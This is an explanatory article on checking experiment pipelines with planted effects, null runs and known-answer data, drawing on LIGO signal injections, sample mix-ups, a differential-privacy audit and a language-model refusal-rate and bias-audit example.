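# Validating experiment pipelines with planted effects and known-answer data

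## What a planted effect can show about an experiment

To validate an experiment pipeline with planted effects, an experimenter runs it on data whose correct answer is already known and compares the output with that answer before turning to the real question. Statisticians usually call this fake-data or simulated-data checking. Physicists talk of mock data and injected signals, and laboratory biologists use positive controls as a similar check.

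A pipeline is every step from raw data or model to reported result, including data handling, scoring and statistics. The definition is this wide because bugs turn up throughout. Gwardys (2026) examined 28 reproduced bugs from the programming forum Stack Overflow for *torchtest2*, a library of automatic checks for neural-network code. A tool that inspects a model and one batch of data before training could detect only 3 of them.

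A silent error lets code finish and produce output in the expected form, but makes the result wrong. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, counted such errors in programs that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to answer 30 questions from Eurostat data. When the model had only the question, the dataset's name and the required output format, 71 of 90 programs ran, and 46 of those 71 (65%) gave a wrong answer. With a description of the dataset's codes and up to three attempts, the share fell to 18 of 87 (21%).

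Human-written analyses have the same problem. Groenewegen, Boerma and colleagues (2022), in *Task shifting from general practitioners to practice assistants and nurses*, withdrew a survey of 34 countries because they had recoded "not applicable (no nurse in my practice)" as "yes" instead of "no". Their co-authors, their institute's internal reviewers and the journal's referees all missed the error, which was found only after a reader asked a question. PLOS One's *Retraction* (2026) of a paper on a US hospital programme cites a coding error in the p-values; the corrected analysis shows no causal relation. The fault can also be in software that the experimenter's code relies on. *Ekka* (2026) classifies 70 issues in the software that serves language models, and in one class the text looks valid while scores on standard benchmarks drop.

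A plausible result doesn't rule out any of these problems. It is evidence that the code works only to the extent that broken code would have given an implausible result, which is rarely the case on an open question. For example, if one language model's refusal rate is measured as 5 percentage points higher than another's, that seems plausible, but so would a difference of 10 points.

Habit makes this worse. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, describe four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s that differed from the later value by about 17 km/s. They cite a guess, from a post-mortem, that an investigator looks for errors until the number is close to the accepted one, and then stops. They cannot prove that this happened. But where people do work this way, they leave the debugging of expected results unfinished.

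Running the analysis again does not help much either: *Confident and Wrong* reports that *Confident and Wrong* (2026)

 collected from AI coding agents repeated nearly the same wrong fix on every run, so agreement between runs may only mean the same misreading several times over. Nor does ordinary debugging close the gap. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, point out that it tends to deal with crashes and obvious errors, and leaves open whether software that seems to work does what it should.

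Known-answer data helps validate a pipeline because the experimenter knows in advance what a correct pipeline would output. A planted effect is a difference or signal of known size and location that the experimenter adds to test the pipeline. A null run uses data or a model in which there is nothing to find, so every finding is a false alarm. A positive control is a case in which the effect is known to be present. The experimenter may have planted the effect, or it may occur naturally, though the exact size of a natural effect is seldom known.

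### The fake-data check

The simplest version needs one simulated dataset. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, writes in a blog post, *Simulation-based calibration checking (SBC) is stronger than you thought!*, that he often sets the parameters to reasonable values, simulates data from them, fits the model to those data, and checks whether the fit recovers the values with reasonable accuracy. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) adds that the simulated dataset should have the same size, shape and structure as the real one. If the fit does not recover the values, the paper advises simplifying the model until it does, and looking for the fault from there.

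*Checking the procedure with fake-data simulation*, a set of worked notes, shows how closely estimates should match planted values. It keeps the real values of a predictor x and generates the outcome from the line y = 61.9 − 1.1x, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. The fit returns a slope of −1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1, an intercept of 58.8 with an uncertainty of 4.2, and a noise level of 2.7 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Each estimate differs from its planted value by about one uncertainty or less.

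Simulating data has some benefit even before any model is fitted. Gelman argues in *Simulated-data experimentation* (2021) that simulating from a model requires some idea of how the data arise, whereas fitting it can be as simple as pressing a button. Certifying a method requires simulations over many parameter values, but he observes in *Simulation-based calibration* that problems are often severe enough to show up in one dataset, with estimates that blow up or get stuck far from the truth.

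Milder bugs are more awkward, because the estimate lands somewhere respectable.

### A label swap, worked through

Suppose an experimenter gives two language models, A and B, the same 1,000 prompts to find out which refuses more often. To test the pipeline, the experimenter builds a set of answers in which A refuses with probability 20% and B with probability 30%, a planted effect of 10 percentage points. The pipeline has a faulty join, the step that matches each answer to the model that wrote it, which swaps the labels of the two answers on a fraction m of the prompts.

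Write a and b for the true refusal rates. Of the answers filed under A, a share 1 − m came from A and a share m came from B. Provided the affected prompts are not special in some way, the expected rates are:

measured rate for A = (1 − m)a + mb

measured rate for B = (1 − m)b + ma

Subtracting A's rate from B's gives:

measured difference = (1 − m)(b − a) − m(b − a) = (1 − 2m)(b − a)

With m = 0.25, the factor is one half. The measured rates become 22.5% and 27.5%, so the planted 10-point difference shrinks to 5 points. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 0.225 × 0.775/1,000 + 0.275 × 0.725/1,000, or about 1.9 points. The measured difference is therefore about 2.6 standard errors from zero, above the usual threshold of 1.96.

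| True refusal rates | Correct pipeline | A quarter of the labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Planted effect: 20% and 30% | 10 points (5.2 standard errors) | 5 points (2.6 standard errors) |
| Null run: 20% and 20% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Real models: 20% and 24% | 4 points (2.2 standard errors) | 2 points (1.1 standard errors) |

A check that only tests whether the planted effect was detected typically passes, though sampling noise would make it fail about one time in four. The null run also passes, because mixing two groups that refuse equally often changes nothing. The experimenter then compares real models that differ by 4 points, but the chance of detecting the difference has dropped from roughly 58% to 19%. The experimenter will probably report that the two models refuse about equally often.

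The planted run's estimate of 5 points is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which is evidence of an effect, but it is also 2.6 standard errors below the planted 10 points. In *Simulation-based calibration*, Gelman tentatively suggests a measure of this kind: the estimate minus the true value, divided by the estimate's uncertainty. The effect's direction also needs checking, because if the join swaps every label (m = 1), the pipeline returns a highly significant 10 points in favour of the wrong model.

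Even a size check can miss small errors. At m = 0.05, the pipeline measures the planted 10-point effect as 9 points, which is only half a standard error off, and no one would notice. Planted data are easy to generate, so the experimenter can use more of them. With some 33,000 prompts per model, the 1-point error would be three standard errors. Alternatively, the experimenter can plant exactly 200 refusals for one model and exactly 300 for the other. If the scoring involves no randomness, any result other than 10.0 then means there is a bug.

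Medical statisticians use a similar formula. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, consider trials that misclassify some patients' outcomes, which multiplies the measured difference between treatments by sensitivity + specificity − 1. Setting both to 1 − m gives 1 − 2m, although there the error flips outcomes rather than group labels. In a sildenafil trial with sensitivity 0.97 and specificity 0.88, their correction raises the difference from 34 points to about 40. The clean null run also has a parallel in epidemiology. Burstyn, Yang and Schnatter (2014), in *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, note that random errors in recording who was exposed reduce the power to detect an effect but, in the simple case, do not change the rate of false alarms under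 the null.

*Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data* (Broman, Keller and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case much like the example. At least 18% of the DNA samples in a mouse study were mixed up, many of them by one or two positions on the plate. Coat colour was a natural positive control, because a single gene on chromosome 2 determines whether these mice are tan or black. With the wrong labels, the analysis still found that gene, with a LOD score of 64. (The score is the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio, and the threshold for some of the study's other searches was 5.) Correcting the labels raised the score to 110. For insulin level, where the genetic effects are weaker, four chromosomes scored above 4 before the correction and nine did after it.

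Broman and colleagues were most surprised by how strong the results had been beforehand. They had become suspicious because some mice had X chromosomes that did not match their recorded sex. *Whose sample is it anyway?* made the same comparison of sex labels with data across many gene-expression datasets and found at least one mismatch in nearly half of them.

### The four outcomes

An experimenter who runs both planted and null data can get four results, and different bugs show up in each.

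| Data | Pipeline's report | Bugs this can reveal | What can still hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted effect | Effect | Partial or complete label swaps, unit errors and lost data, if the size, direction or place is wrong | Bugs that create effects from nothing; distortions smaller than the noise |
| Planted effect | No effect | Bugs that destroy the signal, such as a scorer that gives every answer the same mark | The sample may simply be too small, with no bug at all |
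| Null | Effect | Bugs that manufacture effects, such as a wrong p-value formula or a scorer that favours one group | One false alarm may be chance |
| Null | No effect | None | Any bug that weakens or erases real effects |

Planted effects and null data cannot replace each other. Suppose the faulty join, instead of swapping labels, outputs four copies of every answer. The refusal rates do not change, so the pipeline still recovers the planted 10-point difference and passes the size check. But it now computes its standard error from 4,000 answers per model instead of 1,000, and gets half the true value. On null data it will report a difference in about one run in three, compared with one in twenty for a correct pipeline. A single null run would probably miss this fault, so checking the error rate requires repeated runs.

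A commenter on *Simulated-data experimentation*, who said he was going by memory, described a much less subtle case. Given the fossil record, a published model reproduced a peak of extinctions about 50 million years ago. When a critic fed the model random data, nearly any input produced the same peak.

A pipeline can also miss a real effect, as the scoring code in Necula's Eurostat study did. The first version of the code required rankings to use the key "code" and units to be written in words, but the instructions to the model mentioned neither requirement. It therefore marked programs wrong even when they followed the instructions and got the figures right, which lowered measured accuracy by 23.4 points in one condition. Testing the code on one correct answer, written by hand from the instructions alone, would have exposed the fault before the first run.

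Tools that check for bugs also need to be tested both on models with planted bugs and on models without them. Gwardys planted 17 classes of silent bug in healthy neural networks, compared each altered model with the original, and did not count alarms that the tool also raised on the original. On 191 models from unfamiliar families, the tool flagged 78% of the planted bugs and none of the control changes, which do not affect a model's behaviour.

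### When the test data differ from the real data

Failing to recover a known answer is more informative than succeeding. *Bayesian Workflow* calls it hopeless to expect sensible inferences from real data if a model cannot recover the true parameter values from data it generated itself, but recovering them does not guarantee sensible inferences either. *SPT Clusters with DES and HST Weak Lensing. I* (2023), which prepares an analysis of galaxy clusters, reports that its pipeline recovers the input parameters from mock catalogues. The paper says this confirms that the code implements the model, but cannot show whether the model describes the real clusters.

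A failed test also needs careful interpretation, since the bug may be in the program that made the test data. Cook and colleagues presume that program to be correct because it is easier to write than the one being tested, and they suggest checking its output against quantities worked out by hand. A misunderstanding that the experimenter builds into both programs is worse, because their results will agree and the test will miss the error.

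The test may also bypass part of the pipeline. *Towards the LSST DESC pipeline for cosmology with galaxy clusters* (2026), from a collaboration preparing to analyse a large sky survey, feeds mock measurements directly into its inference code and states that this leaves the software that extracts measurements from the data untested. Artificial cases can also be too clean. Real models triggered false alarms for Gwardys that neither the tool's own test suite nor randomly generated networks had triggered.

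In the refusal experiment, planting the refusal "I can't help with that" tests whether the scorer detects refusals in roughly those words. Real models may also refuse by changing the subject or by answering only the harmless half of a request. The scorer could miss all of these refusals, and planting more copies of the stock phrase would not reveal the problem.

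## Where in the pipeline the effect is planted

A planted effect tests only the steps that come after the point where it enters the pipeline. In the refusal experiment, the pipeline sends prompts to two models, collects the answers, matches each answer to its model, scores it as a refusal or not, and compares the rates. If the experimenter plants the 10-point difference by typing 200 refusals out of 1,000 for model A and 300 out of 1,000 for model B into the finished table of scores, the pipeline returns exactly 10 points, because the comparison doesn't use the output of the faulty join that swaps a quarter of the labels. If the experimenter plants the same refusals among the raw answers instead, the join swaps their labels too, and the pipeline returns about 5 points.

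Planting an effect early in the pipeline tests more steps, but it usually takes more work and makes a failure harder to trace. Planting effects at more than one point helps locate the fault. For example, if the pipeline recovers an effect planted after matching and scoring but misses one planted before them, the fault must lie in one of those two steps.

### Three ways to plant a gravitational wave

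Physicists at LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory, have worked with this trade-off for more than twenty years. LIGO has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, each with two long arms. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts. The strain is this difference divided by the arm length, and analysts search the recorded strain for signals.

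In *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates*, Knee, Riles and Sun (2026) planted signals in three places. They were looking for the faint, steady gravitational waves that a spinning neutron star should emit, and had 562 candidates to follow up, each a small patch of sky paired with a narrow frequency band.

Their first test used fully synthetic data, made of computer-generated noise with 20 simulated signals for each candidate, 11,240 in all. The search compares the data with a grid of possible signals, and a real signal can fall between the grid points. Because the planted signals were loud, any shortfall in the detection score came from the grid. The median shortfall was 5.8%, which they judged acceptable. Synthetic data are easy to generate, and the experimenter knows everything about them, including the noise. But using them assumes that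 real noise behaves like the generated noise. LIGO's does not, because it contains hum from the mains supply and vibrations of the detector.

Semi-synthetic data avoid that assumption. The experimenter adds a known effect to real data, or removes one, while keeping the data's structure. Statisticians also call these plasmode data, and some audits of bias in AI models use them. LIGO's version is the software injection, in which an analyst adds a simulated waveform to strain the detector has already recorded. Knee and colleagues did this 1,000 times per candidate, half simulating isolated neutron stars and half simulating stars in wide binary orbits, to find how strong a signal must be to be detected 95% of the time.

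More than half a million injections take a lot of computing, so the researchers searched only close to each planted signal and skipped the three vetoes, the checks that discard detector artefacts. As they acknowledge, their sensitivity figures describe the search before the vetoes. These injections would not have revealed a veto that was discarding good signals.

Semi-synthetic data also require the experimenter to know what the real data already contain. Suppose an experimenter splits 2,000 answers from one model into two groups at random, then overwrites 10% of the second group with refusals to plant an effect of 10 points. If the model already refuses 20% of the time, a fifth of the overwritten answers were already refusals, so the true difference is only 8 points and a pipeline that correctly reports 8 will appear to have a bug. To plant 10 points, the experimenter has to overwrite one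 in eight of the second group's non-refusals, and must identify those without using the scorer under test.

The third option is to inject the signal at the source. In a hardware injection, LIGO's staff push on a detector's mirrors with a laser, and the instrument records the resulting signal. They simulated signals from a set of neutron stars this way throughout the observing run. Knee and colleagues looked for five of them and found four. The one they missed was the strongest, but its frequency was falling about 17 times faster than the search allowed. It would have drifted by half a hertz over the 237 days of data, while each search covered a band of 1/32 Hz. The search missed it because of a deliberate limit on its range, not a bug.

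Tau and Whelan (2025), in *Investigating Hardware Injections in LIGO O3 Data*, value hardware injections because the signal enters before anyone cleans or prepares the data. They searched for two that imitated Scorpius X-1, a neutron star that draws matter from a companion, without using the true parameters. They found one, with an orbital period within a thousandth of a second of the planted 23 hours. They missed the other, which was weaker and lay at a higher frequency, where searching takes more computation. They could see it when they looked again at its true parameters, using longer stretches of data at a time. A full search at that depth would take about 350,000 processor-days, so a real signal of that kind would have gone unnoticed too.

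### Checking software injections against hardware ones

Measuring what share of signals a search finds takes a great many injections. LIGO couldn't do them all in hardware, because each hardware injection pushes the detector's mirrors, which disturbs its observation of the sky. It therefore used a few hardware injections to check the software ones, then relied on software injections for most of the measurement.

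Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* describes the first such test, made just after LIGO's first science run in 2002. The team moved the mirrors the way a signal from two neutron stars spiralling together would have moved them, at simulated distances of 10 to 80 kiloparsecs (roughly 33,000 to 260,000 light years). The search found all of these signals and timed them to within 1/4096 of a second, one sample of the data. The distances it measured were correct to within the uncertainty of the detector's calibration, but that uncertainty was about 30%, so the test could have missed a 20% error in the distance scale. A closer comparison wasn't possible because the reference signal that normally tracks the calibration was off during the test.

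Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, report a tighter check. After each of LIGO's first two confirmed detections, the team injected ten similar signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. They predicted each signal's signal-to-noise ratio by adding the same waveform in software 50 times to data recorded near that moment. The search found 19 of the 20 signals, and their ratios broadly agreed with the predictions. In the clearest exception, the ratio was 16.1 instead of the predicted 22.1 at one detector, and 10.9 instead of 13.4 at the second, where a loud burst of noise had followed the injection. The missed signal had a predicted ratio of 6 at the second detector but fell below the search's cut-off of 5.5, which ordinary noise will sometimes cause.

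Some faults show up only with hardware injections. LIGO discards stretches of data when auxiliary sensors, such as seismometers and microphones, pick up a disturbance. If one of those sensors also responded to gravitational waves, the veto would discard real signals. A software injection would miss this fault because it changes only the strain record, so the sensor would not react. Biwer and colleagues describe a test in which the team made three sets of 12 very loud hardware injections at each detector, then examined thousands of auxiliary channels. The only channels that reacted were those plainly tied to measuring or controlling the arm lengths.

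An effect planted at the mirrors still enters slightly after the start of the pipeline, because the laser applies a force to a hanging mirror and a real wave does not. The laser is also too weak to imitate some high-frequency signals. The injection equipment delayed signals by about 150 microseconds, and at one site it cut out at random times for reasons the team never found. The staff measure the laser light that bounces off the mirror to check what they actually planted.

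### The Big Dog injection

In the tests described so far, the analysts knew they were running a test. In a blind injection, a small team plants the signal in secret, so the test also covers whether the analysts believe the pipeline's output, what they check, and when they stop checking.

In the autumn of 2009, LIGO and its European partner Virgo gave about five people permission to plant signals in the detectors' data, LIGO physicists Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein recall in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. Everyone else knew only that the team might plant a few signals, or none. On 16 September 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner during the night. The detectors had recorded the kind of rising chirp that two massive objects make as they spiral together. After a short discussion, he and eight colleagues pointed robotic telescopes at the apparent source. They called the signal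 the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major.

The collaboration spent six months trying to explain the signal away, without knowing that it was fake. Fairhurst's *The Big Dog “GW event”!* gives a false alarm rate of less than one in 7,000 years. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) notes that a loud disturbance hit one detector nine seconds before the merger, but it did not overlap with the signal, which crossed the detector's sensitive band in under four seconds. On 14 March 2011 the members met in California and voted to approve a paper announcing the first direct evidence of gravitational waves. The laboratory's director told them that the signal was fake only after the vote.

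Klein and Roodman's account of the speed of light shows why secrecy is worth the trouble. If investigators stop looking for errors once a number seems right, an injection can't test that habit when they already know the answer. Kanner and Weinstein saw some colleagues tempted to dismiss the signal because they thought the detectors weren't sensitive enough, and others tempted to promote it because a Nobel Prize might follow. The possibility that the signal was fake gave both groups a reason to doubt themselves. It also forced several hundred people to agree on how much evidence would be enough, and they reused the resulting checklist when the first real signal arrived in 2015.

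One success in one attempt, though, is weak evidence of how often a search finds such signals. An earlier round had two planted signals, an inspiral and a short burst. The search in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) found the inspiral but missed the burst, which it did not target.

The clearest errors the Big Dog exposed were in the injection. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged, while the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in a different part of the sky. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* explains that the injection team had used old software with two bugs. An outdated waveform model made the pair look like two black holes, and a sign error at one detector shifted the apparent position. Once the analysts allowed for both, they recovered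 the right values. *Big Dig* (2013), a note by a co-chair of the review of the analysts' estimates, calls this the first realistic test of the parameter-estimation codes and says it led to a unified code library and further consistency checks.

Blind injections can also mislead researchers years later, when no one remembers them. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) ran a modern search on LIGO data from 2005 to 2010 and found what looked like a merger of two neutron stars on 5 June 2007. Noise alone would produce something so convincing about once in a billion years. The public list of injections had no entry within four hours of it. But there was a suspicious spike at the moment of merger, as if someone had cut a waveform off too early, and the team then checked the control signals for the mirrors. One of them, in a channel that LIGO had used for blind injections, followed the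 same chirp. The team concluded that the signal was a malformed blind injection that no one had written down. Anyone who plants effects in data that others will reuse needs to keep a register of them. In machine learning, a forgotten plant could end up in a later model's training data, as leaked test questions do.

By 2016 LIGO had stopped using blind injections. Biwer and colleagues report that there were none in the first observing run of the upgraded detectors and that LIGO planned no more. They don't say why, though by then the collaboration had real signals to work on.

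### Entry points in machine learning

The choices are similar in an experiment on a language model. Activations, in the table, are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, which researchers often save and analyse later.

| Where the effect enters | An example | Bugs the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training documents | Add documents that teach one model to refuse questions about a made-up topic | Mistakes in collecting or filtering the real documents before this point |
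| Prompts | Add an instruction to refuse to a tenth of the prompts | A training run that skipped half its data, or saved the wrong version of the model |
| Stored activations | Add a known pattern to half of the saved activations | Activations saved from the wrong layer or the wrong word; prompts cut short |
| Results table | Type in scores with a known difference | Swapped labels, a faulty scorer, and anything earlier |

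The size of the effect is known exactly in the bottom row and less certainly towards the top. A model told to refuse may answer anyway, and a model may learn little from a handful of added documents. When such a test fails, the experimenter can't tell at once whether the pipeline missed the effect or the effect never existed. LIGO checks that the effect was present by measuring the reflected laser light. With a language model, the experimenter could read a sample of the answers by hand.

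Despite that uncertainty, planting in the training data can find bugs that a later test would miss. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used this method on software described as training image classifiers with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no one can learn much from a trained model about whether any single example was in its training data. The training algorithm provides this guarantee by adding random noise. The strength of the guarantee is measured by a number called ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

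The guarantee has a consequence that anyone can test. Imagine an attacker who looks at a model and guesses whether a certain image was in its training data. The true positive rate is the share of models trained on the image for which the attacker says yes, and the false positive rate is the share of yeses among models that never saw it. Apart from a tiny correction, differential privacy requires that

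true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ e^ε

The software's claimed ε was 0.21, and e^0.21 is about 1.23. No attack should therefore classify the image as training data more than 1.23 times as often for models trained on it as for models trained without it.

Tramèr and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten digit, gave it a wrong label, drew a checkerboard in one corner, and added it to a standard training set of 60,000 digits. They trained 100,000 models with the extra image and 100,000 without it. Their attack flagged a model as trained on the planted image whenever the model's error on that image fell below a fixed threshold. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. With a very generous allowance for chance, the true rates were at least 4,491 and at most 274 per 100,000, a ratio of at least 16.4. The natural logarithm of 16.4 is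 about 2.79, so ε had to be more than ten times the claimed value.

They had picked the image and the threshold in trial runs, and they discarded those models so that the choice could not bias the result in their favor. They used more models than the test needed. They estimated that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

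The bug was in how the code calculated the amount of noise. The algorithm clips each example's influence on a training step to a fixed limit and adds noise in proportion to that limit. The code divided the limit by the batch size, 4,096, which would have been correct if it had clipped before averaging over the batch, but it averaged first. One example's influence could therefore be 4,096 times the limit used to set the noise, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The planted image exposed the bug because it went through the averaging, clipping and noise steps in that order. Testing only the noise generator, by giving it a limit and measuring its output, would have missed the bug because the noise did match the limit in the code.

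A failed attack would not have shown that the software was private, because the guarantee covers every possible example and Tramèr and colleagues tried only a few.

The audit also didn't locate the fault; Tramèr and colleagues had to find it in the code. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, argue that end-to-end audits generally share this weakness and also need too many runs for complicated programs. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one person's record, and replays the same random outputs at each noise step. Any change in a part of the program that should not depend on the data is then a leak. The tool also measures how much the input to each noise step changes between the two runs, and compares this with the limit declared in the code. A change larger than the limit is the kind of error that Tramèr and colleagues found. When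 tested on 12 open-source libraries, the tool found 13 violations.

### When the generator shares the analyst's mistake

A planted effect does not expose a misunderstanding that the experimenter has built into both the test data and the analysis. Suppose the real files mark a refusal as 1, but the experimenter believes that 0 means refusal. The generator writes 0 for each planted refusal, the scorer counts zeros, and the pipeline correctly recovers the planted 10-point difference. On the real models, which refuse 20% and 24% of the time, the scorer counts the answers that were *not* refusals. The experimenter therefore reports refusal rates of 80% and 76%, and the model that refuses less appears to refuse more, by 4 points. Planting more data, or planting it earlier in the pipeline, would not reveal the error as long as the same person's generator produces it.

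Applied mathematicians call a close relative of this problem the "inverse crime". In an inverse problem, the analyst works backwards from measurements to their cause, for instance from voltages on a patient's skin to a picture of the tissue inside. This requires a forward model, which computes the measurements that a given cause would produce. Wirgin's *The inverse crime* traces the phrase to a standard reference work, which used it for generating test data with the same model that the analysis then inverts. The reference work calls for data from a solver with "no connection" to the one in the analysis. Otherwise the approximations in the forward model cancel out, and recovery looks better than it would be on real measurements.

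Using the same model to generate and analyse the data is still a natural first test, according to *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, on the imaging method that uses voltages on the skin, because a program that fails it has something wrong with it. For later tests, the paper recommends an independent forward model. At the very least, the generator should use a much finer mesh than the analysis, and one that does not simply subdivide the analysis mesh. *A variational framework for Bayesian inversion in moving boundary Darcy flow* (2026), which estimates how easily fluid passes through a material, uses a finer mesh rather than an independent model. It generates its one-dimensional data on 1,000 cells and analyses them on 250. *AdjointFlow* (2026) changes the numerical method instead, training a system on simulated wave measurements from one solver and testing it on measurements from less accurate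 versions.

These changes guard against numerical error, but both sides still solve the same equations. If the equations leave out something that matters in the real material, the test will pass anyway.

How much this matters depends on what the experiment is meant to show. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) concedes that its own experiments could be said to commit the inverse crime. It argues that it only compares several ways of training a network, and that a flaw in the simulated images should affect all of them alike. The ranking did hold when it varied the blur in the test images. The argument is fair for a ranking, but it would not support a claim about how well any of the networks does on real photographs.

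The Big Dog shows how keeping injection and analysis independent can expose an outdated model. The analysts' results disagreed with the injected values because the injection team had used an older waveform model. If both groups had taken that model from the same library, the values would have matched, and the test would not have revealed that the model was outdated. The unified library that followed makes such mismatches less likely, but any error in it could now affect both the injected signals and the analysis. LIGO has at least one check on this. Biwer and colleagues describe a second analysis of hardware injections that compared them directly with numerical simulations of Einstein's equations and got consistent masses and spins.

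In the refusal experiment, a colleague could do the equivalent with little effort by writing the generator from the documentation of the data files, without seeing the analysis code. The colleague would write 1 for a refusal, and the planted difference would come back with the wrong sign. This doesn't work if the documentation is wrong. In that case, a natural positive control, like coat colour in the mouse study, is more useful because no one on the team has to generate it.

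## Measuring false alarms and recovery

One planted run and one null run can reveal a large fault, but they are too few to estimate how often the pipeline recovers a planted effect or raises a false alarm. Twenty null runs would usually expose the faulty join that outputs every answer four times, because the faulty pipeline would raise six or seven false alarms on average, compared with one for a correct pipeline.

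Smaller faults need more runs. If the true false positive rate is p and the experimenter makes n independent null runs, the measured rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 150 null runs at a true false alarm rate of 5%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/150), or about 1.8 percentage points. A correct pipeline will usually show a rate between 1.5% and 8.5%, so a measured 8% is weak evidence of a bug. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 475 runs, and reducing it to half a point takes 1,900. The same formula works for recall, but the standard error is largest when true recall is 50%, and reducing it to half a point then takes 10,000 runs. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, recommend choosing the number of repeats this way. Of the 100 simulation studies they reviewed from one medical statistics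 journal, 93 gave no standard error for their performance figures, and only four justified the number of repeats.

Precision is harder to interpret, because it depends on how many effects the experimenter plants. Suppose a pipeline finds 80% of planted effects and raises four false flags per dataset. With 5 effects planted, it finds 4, so half of its 8 flags are right. With 20 planted, it finds 16, so 80% of its 20 flags are right, although the pipeline hasn't changed. Precision on planted data applies to real data only if real effects are about as common as the planted ones, and usually no one knows whether they are.

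Error in size is the average estimate across all runs, including those in which the pipeline found nothing significant, minus the planted value. In the refusal experiment, a correct pipeline detects a 4-point difference about 58% of the time. It misses the difference when chance makes it look small, so the estimates from the runs that detect it average about 5.2 points. An experimenter who averaged only those runs would wrongly conclude that the pipeline inflates effects by 30%.

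### An audit of intersectional bias

A language model shows intersectional bias if it treats people with two identities differently from how its treatment of each identity separately would predict. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) used planted effects to compare methods for detecting this bias. The researchers generated 10,000 personas, which were short descriptions of fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion and caste. Fourteen language models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, such as "This person is the life of the party". The researchers tested the 738 pairs of identities shared by at least 50 personas. Most of the figures below use nine trait scores computed from the ratings, including anxiety, depression and extraversion.

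Many earlier audits flag a pair of identities if it lies farther from some reference point, such as the population average, than either identity does alone. Rahul and colleagues show the flaw with an example. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than the reference on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the two effects simply add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on one scale and 4 on the other, so her distance from the reference is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. This is farther than either identity alone, so the criterion flags the pair even though the identities don't interact. When two effects are equally large, the criterion flags their sum whenever the angle between them is under 120 degrees.

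Their own method, Addis, compares each pair with an additive prediction instead. It fits one regression to all the personas, with a separate coefficient for every value of every attribute and no terms for combinations:

predicted score = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste

For each pair of identities, Addis averages the difference between actual and predicted scores over the personas that have both, then takes the length of the resulting nine-trait vector. If the effects of the two identities only add, this length is zero apart from noise. The regression includes all six attributes because otherwise, if a pair happened to include many poor personas, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction.

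Real answers can't show which criterion works better, because no one knows which pairs of identities interact in them. So the researchers built semi-synthetic data from the answers of three of the models. Each persona's new score is the overall average, plus the average shift for each of its six identities, plus its leftover (the part of the real score that those averages don't explain) with a randomly chosen sign. If a pair did interact in the real answers, the leftovers of personas with that pair would tend to have the same sign, and the random signs make them cancel. The main effects (the effects of single identities) and the amount of noise remain. To plant an interaction, the researchers shifted the score of every persona with a chosen pair of identities by a known amount, measured in standard deviations of the leftovers.

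The study generated 150 datasets with no planted effect and others with a planted pattern of interactions between gender identity and sexual orientation, one standard deviation in size.

| Criterion | Null data used to set the threshold | False flags per null dataset | Null datasets with any false flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther away than either identity | Shuffled identities | 66.1 | 100% | 47.9% | 0.06 |
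| Farther away than either identity | Main effects kept | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| Addis | Main effects kept | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84.4% | 0.99 |

With shuffled identities, the common criterion flagged 9% of all pairs in data with no interactions. On the real answers of 13 models, it flagged 52 pairs per model, fewer than the 66 it flagged in the null data, so those 52 flags are very little evidence of interactions. Addis flagged 22 pairs per model on average, and only about nine pairs appeared on both lists.

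Addis's own false-alarm rate was 8.7%, although its designers were aiming for 5%. That is 13 of 150 datasets, about two standard errors above the target. The exact 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 14.4% (the paper gives the upper end as 24.4%, apparently a misprint). In a separate check with 500 null datasets in each of 22 settings, the rate averaged 4.8% and ranged from 2.6% to 7.0%. The excess in the first test may well have been chance, though the larger check did not use the same mix of models.

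The gap in recall also somewhat overstates how well Addis performs, because the planted pattern came from pairs that Addis had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair.

### What the null data have to keep

Shuffling assigns each persona's answers to another persona's identities. This removes every interaction, but it also removes the main effects, so every group ends up near the population average. In the example, the Muslim woman's answers are 1 point farther from that average than the larger of her two separate effects. In shuffled data that excess would be close to zero, so the test flags it. The test has correctly rejected the hypothesis that identity makes no difference, but the audit was supposed to test whether two identities interact. *Permutation tests for experimental data* calls reordering the outcomes "generally indefensible"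 when other variables also affect them.

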